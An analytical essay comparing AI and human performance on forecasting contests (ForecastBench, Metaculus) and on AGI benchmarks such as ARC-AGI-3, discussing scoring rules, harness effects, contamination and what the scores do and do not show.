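A benchmark with stored questions can't always distinguish a model that works out an answer from one that saw it in training. Questions about future events avoid this problem, because nobody can train a model on the result of an election that hasn't happened yet. Metaculus (2026), a company that runs a forecasting website, says its tests resist contamination for this reason.

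The questions are varied enough to exclude a system that predicts only the weather. In early 2026, Metaculus asked AI systems about elections, epidemics, law, space, sport and business, among other subjects.

### The Brier score

Many comparisons of forecasters use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the formula is:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gives to "yes", and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose the question is whether a company will apply for a stock-market listing before March 15, and a forecaster says 80%. The score is 0.04 if the company applies and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

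Like log loss, the Brier score gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening expects a score of 0.16 if they say 80% and 0.20 if they claim to be certain. But the Brier score can't exceed 1, while log loss has no upper limit, so the two can rank forecasters differently. In the invented example below, each forecaster gives the same probability on 20 questions, and the event happens in 19 of them.

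| Probability given every time | Average Brier score | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.070 | 0.42 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.050 | 0.50 bits |

The very confident forecaster does better on the Brier score but, because of one mistake, worse on log loss. Log loss is the better guide when a confident mistake would be disastrous.

### AI systems against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions. A program generates half of them from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from websites where people bet on or forecast events, and often concern one-off events such as an election or a new law.

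The human standard on ForecastBench is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and others, which found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

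In ForecastBench's early results, the median forecast from members of the public ranked second, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every language model. A year later it had dropped to 22nd, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The best model then, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute's later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reports a gap of 0.017, or about a year of progress. The institute expected language models to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

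The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters. A statistical test comparing the superforecasters with the leading AI system, from the company Cassi AI, gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a lead for the superforecasters at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The test did not detect a difference in accuracy for any of these systems, but that doesn't show that there is none.

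ForecastBench now reports scores as a Brier Index, which equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after an adjustment for difficulty. Perfect forecasts score 100, and saying 50% every time scores about 50. In early July, the superforecasters still had the highest overall index, 69.3. Foresight-v3 was fourth with 67.7, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, published by its developer, Lightning Rod. On the questions from betting and forecasting sites alone, Cassi's system was slightly ahead of the superforecasters by August, with 76.6 to their 75.6.

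The superforecasters and the latest AI systems answered entirely different questions, which weakens the comparison. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

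Another objection is that with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. One of the superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raised this point. A round with hundreds of new questions would help address both objections, provided people and AI systems answered the same ones.

### Forecasts copied from markets

For each question from a betting or forecasting site, ForecastBench gives the forecaster the site's own probability ten days before the forecast is due. A forecaster who repeats this probability can therefore get a respectable score without knowing anything about the event. The superforecasters also had these probabilities.

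Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, calculated that repeating the market's number would earn a Brier Index of 70.93. About 75% of the entries on the August 2026 leaderboard scored no better than that. Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would be significantly better than the market if tested on its own.

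The institute's own models scored 51.5 without the number, barely better than forecasting 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored even higher by repeating the number unchanged.

Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. Copying the market would produce such a correlation, but a well-informed forecaster should also agree with a well-informed market most of the time. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, measured how much information models add to the price. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, they added almost nothing, and larger models did no better. In the one round with published human forecasts, the superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models. The paper is a preprint, and its result for models alone leaves open whether a system built around one,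 such as Cassi's, adds more.

Good Judgment also describes a test by the *Financial Times* on the interest-rate decisions of the US Federal Reserve. The AI system only matched the market and, according to its written reasoning, had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market gave it a chance in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but their Brier score was less than 0.01 better than the market's, so a single decision is very weak evidence of better judgement.

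Relying on a market price can be intelligent. If a forecaster could read only one thing about an event, the price would often be the best choice, and finding it would be a good use of limited attention. But ForecastBench's organisers give every forecaster the price, so the score doesn't measure the ability to find it. Only an improvement on the price is good evidence of predictive ability.

### Bots against professionals

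Metaculus compares AI systems and people on the same questions at about the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots (automated forecasting programs) answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, combined their forecasts, and compared the result with the professionals' combined forecasts.

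The score depends on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome, so it works much like log loss. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The last column below gives an approximate equivalent of each score for yes-or-no questions. The scores come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1.

| Season | Bots' score | Clear win for professionals? | Bots' probability when professionals gave the outcome 70% |
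|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 70% |

The gap had almost disappeared by 2026. With 99 shared questions, the 95% interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been the more accurate. The summer result was even closer, with a p-value of 0.935. These tournaments are better evidence than ForecastBench that leading AI systems have caught up with very good human forecasters, because both sides answered the same questions.

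Individual bots still trailed the professionals. In spring, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, and in summer four did. Combining forecasts helps because the errors of different forecasters partly cancel out. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the team of professionals, while the ten bots together scored −1.25. Adding weak bots lowered the score, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

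The bots also involve a good deal of human engineering. The winner of the spring tournament, GreeneiBot2, ran several news and web searches in parallel, took screenshots of relevant pages, and combined the forecasts from several runs. Metaculus entered 65 simpler bots that shared one prompt but used different language models. The prompt included instructions to consider how much time was left, describe how the event might or might not happen, and remember that the world usually changes slowly. The best of these bots, which used GPT-5.1 and a news service, was the only one to reach the top 20.

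Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* covered 39 developers. The organisers concluded that this surrounding software, or scaffolding, makes a much larger difference when everyone uses a leading model. If a developer has decided which sources to search and how to combine the answers, the developer has done part of the selection. The score therefore reflects the whole system, not only the language model.

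### The 2026 Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots. On September 5, 2026, an AI system won it for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, while people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centre construction.

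Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. It beat bots from four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them. This suggests that a small team can build a strong forecaster from existing models, though a single win could also be largely due to luck.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the tournaments against professionals. Its human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters, and contestants earn more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the answer. This scoring favors bots, because they can check the news every hour for four months and most people don't have time to. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such contests to exhibition matches. The next Cup runs until January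 1, 2027, according to Metaculus (2026).

Some developers also bet on their systems' forecasts. This comes closer to the wider definition in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, which requires a system to benefit from its predictions. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, but people hear about the biggest winners and rarely about those who lost money. Another company, FutureSearch, gained 6% on an initial $100,000 between June and September, which is a less extreme result to generalise from.

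### IQ and people's forecasts

If intelligence is accurate prediction, people with higher IQs should make better forecasts. Chris Dawson of the University of Bath tested this in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), using a large, nationally representative survey of people over 50 in England. The participants had taken several cognitive tests and estimated their own chances of living to a certain age. Dawson compared these estimates with official life tables, which give the average chances for people of the same age and sex.

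People in the lowest 2.5% for IQ made errors more than twice as large as those of people in the highest 2.5%. Dawson also used genetic differences associated with intelligence to examine whether higher intelligence caused the better estimates. The result supports a link between IQ and prediction, but comparing the extremes makes the link look stronger than it would among people of ordinary ability.

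A life table is also an imperfect standard for judging people's forecasts of their own survival. Suppose the table gives a 65-year-old an 80% chance of reaching 75, but that person has a serious heart condition and estimates 50%. The study records an error of 30 percentage points, although 50% may be the better forecast. Dawson adjusted for health and lifestyle, which reduces this problem but can't remove it, because people know things about themselves that surveys don't cover.

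The study tested only participants' forecasts about their own lives. They did not have to choose among sources or forecast unfamiliar events. The study therefore supports the first half of the prediction definition, accuracy, but has little bearing on generality or limited attention. The laboratory studies of attention control measured selection and reasoning, but not forecasts of real events.

### What the questions leave out

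Forecasting contests favour events that someone can check soon and without argument. The Cup covers about four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the benchmark's questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest time horizons. Many important decisions depend on what will happen in five or ten years, and AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test them on that.

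Contests also rarely include questions about what would happen if someone intervened. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how a change in police funding would affect crime. About a year before the article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, which are about how likely one event is if another happens. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts told the article's author that they thought AI systems were still worse at such questions than the best superforecasters, but that they expected the systems to improve gradually.

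Even a good conditional forecast may not show what would happen if someone intervened, because two events can go together without one causing the other. A barometer's needle often falls before a storm, but pushing it down by hand does not cause one. A contest would have to include some real interventions, such as a randomised trial of a new policy, to test whether a system can predict their effects.

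Questions with an obvious answer are a different problem, because a forecaster can score well on them without insight into any particular event. If only 3% of events of some kind happen, a forecaster who says 3% every time has an average Brier score of 0.029, equivalent to a Brier Index of 83 before any adjustment. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. The benchmark reduces the problem by comparing each forecast with the market's, but such questions still give a good forecaster little room to improve on the market's forecast.

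### Leakage from the past

Waiting for events to happen takes months, so developers often test their systems on past events instead. They choose a model whose training ended before the event and give it only documents from before the event. They can then test many versions of a system on the same question, which wouldn't work with a human forecaster because the person would remember the answer.

But the answer can leak into the test. A search may return an old article that its publisher has since updated, or the model's training data may include later text than the developer thinks. The choice of questions can also hint at the answer, because few people would now ask whether a particular small bank was about to fail in 2023 unless something had happened to it.

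Leaking even a small share of the answers can greatly improve a system's score. Suppose a system has an average Brier score of 0.101, as GPT-4.5 did, and then learns the answers to a fifth of the questions. If those questions are of average difficulty, its score improves to 0.081, the same as the superforecasters', even though it is no better at forecasting. Claims based on past events therefore need much stronger checks than claims based on future ones.

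### Reading without a limit

None of these scores includes the cost of a forecast. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If the scores included money, AI systems would win easily even if they were slightly less accurate. But FutureSearch's price doesn't show how much computation went into training the underlying models.

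AI systems also read far more than people can. In a trial described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's system read 16 websites within two minutes. Telling the Future estimates that a language model can do a week of the author's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board. The author thinks that people often use judgement in place of analysis that would take them too long, and that AI systems can do the analysis.

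A system that reads everything has a real advantage in forecasting, but it has less need to choose well what to read, so the contests are a poor test of limited attention. To test selection, an examiner could prepare 40 documents about each question, show the forecaster only their titles and sources, and let the forecaster open five. People and AI systems would follow the same rule, and neither could search for anything else. The examiner would also have to remove market prices, because one document containing them could help the forecaster more than all the others.

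The invented results below show average log loss in bits for a person and an AI system.

| Documents read | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Five picked at random | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Five of the forecaster's choice | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| All 40 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The AI system forecasts better than the person when both read all the documents, but the person forecasts better when both read five. Choosing the documents instead of receiving a random selection improves the person's forecasts by 0.09 bits and the AI system's by only 0.02. The row for no documents matters because a model's training data may already include a lot about the subject.

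A shared time limit would be less useful because the result would mostly reflect reading speed. An hour severely limits a person with 40 long documents but hardly limits a program. Speed may be what a customer cares about, but the result would not show which of the two is better at deciding what to read.

Neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus tournaments limit reading in this way, and no published contest seems to put people and AI systems under the same limit. The closest is the leaderboard that Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes, where different models answer questions with a fixed prompt. The fixed prompt makes the comparison between models fairer, but if a news service chooses the articles, the leaderboard tests how well the models use information selected for them.

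## Benchmark measures and where their verdicts differ

A benchmark can test whether a system books a journey correctly or learns an unfamiliar game, while a forecasting score only measures a system's probabilities. Each benchmark task has a clear rule for success, and people can attempt the same tasks, so the scores can be compared with human performance. Scores in bits often lack that comparison. Some of the tasks also resemble paid work. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects the results that OpenAI reports for its model GPT-6 Astra, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

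To judge a system's general intelligence, evaluators must choose tasks and decide how to combine the results. One of the main approaches uses the tests that psychologists give to people, another compares the system with a sample of adults, and another measures how efficiently the system learns something new.

### Tests made for people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from more than a century of mental testing. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each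 is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as an AGI.

The domains divide into narrower abilities. In general knowledge, for example, common sense, science, social science, history and culture are worth 2 points each. One of the common-sense questions is what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the kinds of task but not a fixed set of questions, and anyone can test a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to train for, but two examiners could reach different totals.

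GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 received 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics but only 28 of the other 70. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The project page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still gave scores for only these two models in August 2026.

The total depends heavily on how the examiner combines the domain scores. Giving half the weight to knowledge, literacy and mathematics would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 68%. Multiplying the ten domain scores together would reduce it to zero, because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. Some points are also much harder to gain than others, so a score of 57% does not mean that researchers have done 57% of the work. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the advances that could close the remaining gaps into ordinary engineering, breakthroughs on the scale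 of the first reasoning models, and shifts as large as the arrival of transformers.

Attention is part of two domains, working memory and on-the-spot reasoning, rather than a domain of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues describe on-the-spot reasoning as the flexible control of attention to solve new problems. Time counts toward the score through the speed domain, but a very slow system would lose those ten points and little else.

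### A profile without a total

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem of weights by reporting a separate result for each of their ten faculties. Eight are basic faculties, such as perception, learning and attention. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several basic faculties together.

Under one scoring rule, a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, so a high score in mathematics cannot make up for an inability to remember last week. GPT-5 would fail under this rule because its abilities are uneven, but it scores more than 50% under the other.

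Burnell and colleagues expect that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would do well in many real situations. Most people would fail that standard. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven meets it. A system could therefore fall just short of the standard and still have more even abilities than nearly everyone in the sample.

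The protocol is stricter than most about fair comparison. People and AI systems get the same instructions and answer in the same format. An independent party checks the tasks and the results. Each faculty is tested with several kinds of task, because the format of a single test can make a system look better or worse than it is. The final report should also state how uncertain each result is, since the same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

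Burnell and colleagues exclude speed from their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want examiners to record it for every task. They illustrated their 2026 framework with profiles of three hypothetical systems, so it has not yet produced results for a real one.

### Efficiency at learning something new

François Chollet, the AI researcher who wrote *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from the objection that skill at a task can come from practice or from built-in knowledge. His definition therefore divides what a system achieves by what it started with and what it had to be shown. In simplified form:

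intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system's preparation covered. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system has at the start, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Suppose two people reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 10 hands and the other after 40. If both started with the same knowledge, the first learned more efficiently. But if the first had played a nearly identical game for years, the second may have learned more efficiently. The full formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a real system.

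Chollet's practical version is a series of puzzles. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses the same format with rules that take people about ten times as long to find. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting, a restriction meant to give people and machines similar priors.

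*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes a benchmark of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers used a compression test to check that the games really differed. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Gamez's discount for near-identical environments has the same purpose.

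### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 gives a score for each level that the player completes:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. An AI system that needs twice as many actions gets 25% of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Using fewer actions than people helps only a little, because the ratio cannot exceed 1.15. The examiner stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions, at which point it could earn at most 4% for the level.

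Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that matches the human action count on the first four levels and fails the last scores 10/15, or 67%. An agent that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people do on each one scores 25%. A benchmark that counted only finished games would rank the second agent higher.

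Of these benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to measuring prediction under limited resources. To plan, an agent needs a model that predicts what each action will do, and every action it uses to learn this lowers its score. An agent that chooses informative experiments learns the rules sooner than one that presses keys at random. The agent must also pick out the few objects that matter, because a single uncompressed frame takes 16,384 bits.

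Still, the score records success at goals, so an agent that could predict every next frame but never worked out how to win would score zero. An examiner could measure prediction too by asking the agent for probabilities before each action, such as the chance that a block will move, and calculating the log loss.

The action count does not include reasoning steps or tool calls inside the AI system, so the designers overstate its coverage when they say it combines data, time, computation and risk. As in Legg and Hutter's framework, the game pauses while the agent computes, so an agent can use enormous amounts of computation to save a single action. The public contest on Kaggle limits computation more strictly. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), entries run offline on one graphics processor for nine hours, while commercial models tested over the internet have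 no such limit.

ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Many games had six or more successful players. The action count used as the human standard for each level comes only from people who completed that level, so a typical person who played every game would probably score well below 100%.

### Two scores for one model

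Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra's score on the 55 games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models varied with its harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. With it, Astra could carry forward only the visible notes it wrote, so it lost anything it had worked out but not written down. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long conversation instead of cutting it off.

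Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, compared with 62.7% in its best Standard run. That Standard run cost $26,098, while the adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. Among the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

The Standard result is more relevant to limited attention, because it depends on how well the model chooses what to write down. The adapter result is probably the fairer comparison with people, who can remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Neither score invalidates the other. The Standard result is useful for comparing models from different companies, while the adapter result is more useful for deciding whether to use Astra.

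This disagreement began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, compared with an official 7.8%. (That is nearly a fivefold increase, while OpenAI's title says "tripled", so the two figures may not cover the same games.)

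Chollet responded that general settings available to every customer are fair, but a harness made for the benchmark is not. An experiment in *ARC-AGI-3* supports his objection to such harnesses. In one game, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The researchers had supplied a strategy that worked only in some games.

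Many reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that these scores came from different harnesses and that TNW's own earlier coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for a few months.

Newer models have since scored at or near 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all in November 2026. Its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the adapter run, so the November scores probably also come from the companies' own settings. They should not be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

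### Which cost counts

At its maximum reasoning effort and with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By the benchmark's measure of efficiency, it learned these games faster than people did. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, but now thinks that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game's mechanics.

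The ranking reverses if the examiner compares costs in dollars. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted and another $5 per game completed. Even if only two people in ten solve a game, paying testers until one succeeds would cost about $69 on average. The energy the brain uses costs an estimated 0.067 cents per game.

None of these figures includes the cost of training the model or raising and educating the person. They also compare a company's price for computation with a tester's fee, and either could change without any change in intelligence. But they show why anyone claiming that one system is more efficient has to specify the resource, since Astra uses fewer actions than people do but far more energy.

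### Training for the test

Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai (2024), in *Defining Intelligence*, distinguish intelligence, the maximal capacity to reach a novel goal successfully, from achievement, which is what someone can do after learning or training in a particular area. A person shows intelligence through perception and thought, and an artificial system shows it through computation. A student who has worked through twenty past papers may do very well in an examination, but the mark reflects the studying more than the student's ability to handle an unfamiliar subject.

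By this standard, the same benchmark can measure intelligence in one system and achievement in another. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that the evidence pointed more to artificial achievement and expertise than to artificial intelligence, because developers train systems on tasks similar to those in the tests. They were judging systems much weaker than Astra. The distinction still applies, but it is hard to use because companies seldom publish everything that went into a model's training.

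The older ARC puzzles show how training can defeat a private test. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, check its solutions automatically, and train it on the correct ones. After millions of such puzzles, the private test contains little that is new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* reports some evidence that models had learned the format. Google's Gemini 3 referred to the puzzle colours by the correct numbers in its reasoning, although its instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering.

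ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder by keeping 110 of its 135 games private and making them unlike the 25 public ones. But the format is public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 appeared. Opus 5 scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

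As Ning says, that pattern would fit training on similar games, though Witness cannot identify what Anthropic used for training. There is no comparable result here for Astra. One would be valuable because Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience. If a model has practised on a million similar games, its low action count overstates its intelligence, because the benchmark does not adjust for that practice.

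### Scores that run out

A benchmark also stops being informative when every system passes it. Ten models on ARC Prize's list score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so their scores don't show which is best. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to as high as 100% in about eight months. ARC Prize plans further benchmarks, perhaps on open-ended invention, but each new version changes what the scores mean. Examiners who use log loss can test newer systems on new text or events without redesigning the measure.

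Small decisions about scoring can also change a ranking. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. The human standard was then the second-best of ten players. By April, the Foundation had switched to an easier standard, the median player, and Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% to Gemini's 0.40%. The new rule may not explain the whole change, because GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, and an easier standard should have raised it.

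Zhou and colleagues address saturation by rating what each question demands. Their system, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), uses 18 scales covering attention, reasoning, several fields of knowledge and other demands. A language model follows written rules to rate each question on every scale. The examiner then estimates a system's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which the system succeeds half the time. Adding harder questions extends a scale without changing the meaning of its lower levels.

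Rating what each question requires also helps to explain wrong answers. Suppose a benchmark is meant to test reasoning, but its questions need little reasoning and a lot of specialist chemistry. A model that fails may reason well but lack the chemistry knowledge, which the ratings would show but an average score would hide. Zhou and colleagues rated questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 language models. The ratings predicted which new questions a model would answer correctly, and did so better than rival methods on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not include Astra.

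Another option is to measure only generality, not intelligence. An examiner would use something like the generality score from Hernández-Orallo and others, and leave open whether the system is "really" intelligent. This avoids disputes about inner understanding and fits what most buyers and regulators need to know. But the score still depends on which tasks the examiner chooses, since a program can be perfectly general over a set of word puzzles and useless outside them. It also needs to be reported with a capability score, because a weak system can be general too.

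### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

After Astra's release, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society observes that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. On 10 September 2026, it published a comparison of the public evidence about Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game.

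The evidence in favour includes ARC-AGI-3, the mathematics result, and results in browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. These cover several of the abilities that researchers have suggested as parts of general intelligence, and a narrow system could not do well on all of them.

The main argument against an immediate verdict is that tests are missing. Nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions, and the comparison for Turing's game has to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about current AI, answered Huang with a list of ten very different tasks that he had proposed with Miles Brundage. They count success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. No accepted test can settle the matter, as the AGI Society points out, so people who agree about every score can still disagree about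 whether a system is generally intelligent.

The comparison also shows the risk of combining the successes of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A more capable internal model produced the argument, and Astra helped to formalise and check it, so the proposed proof is stronger evidence about what OpenAI can build than about what Astra can do.

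ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that the model is an AGI. Its caution is reasonable, because success at small puzzle games with fixed rules and definite endings cannot show that a system would learn to manage a school or investigate a crime as efficiently as a person. But anyone who cited the low scores of March 2026 as evidence that AI models could not adapt to new situations has to accept the later scores as evidence that they now can, at least in situations of this kind.

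### The verdicts side by side

The table includes the main measures from earlier sections. A dash marks an empty cell, where there is no known measurement.

| Measure | What it scores | What it charges for | Human comparison | Verdict on current systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, in bits per character | Probability given to the actual text | Nothing, unless the examiner counts the model's size | People did worse than small models from before 2022 | — |
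| Forecasts of real events | Probability given to the actual outcome | Nothing | Professional forecasters on the same questions | Teams of ten bots about level with professionals in 2026 |
| Gamez's predictive intelligence | Match between predicted and actual internal states | Nothing | — | — |
| Capability and generality | Difficulty reached, and evenness of success | Nothing directly | People and other animals | — |
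| AGI score of *A Definition of AGI* | Ten domains with equal weight | Time, in one domain | A well-educated adult, set at 100% | GPT-5: 57%; newer models: — |
| Google DeepMind's cognitive profile | Percentage of adults outperformed in each of ten faculties | Nothing; speed recorded separately | A representative sample of adults | — |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Levels completed and actions used | Actions | Median of the people who completed each level | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% |
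| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | The same | Actions | The same | GPT-6 Astra: 99.9% |
| ADeLe | Level of demand met on each of 18 scales | Nothing | — | — |

Some of the measures conflict because they reward knowledge to different degrees. GPT-5 earned more than half of the AGI score in 2025, but its successor GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026. The AGI score includes points for history, science and good English. The games in ARC-AGI-3 contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so almost nothing in GPT-5.4's training text could help it.

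The measures could now disagree in the opposite direction. Astra does extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, but each game is short and separate, so the benchmark does not test whether a system remembers what it learned days earlier. If Astra stored nothing for the long term, as Hendrycks and colleagues found with GPT-5, it could score at most 90% on their test, however well it played the games. It would also fail to match human generality under DeepMind's rule. No one has yet tested whether Astra has this weakness.

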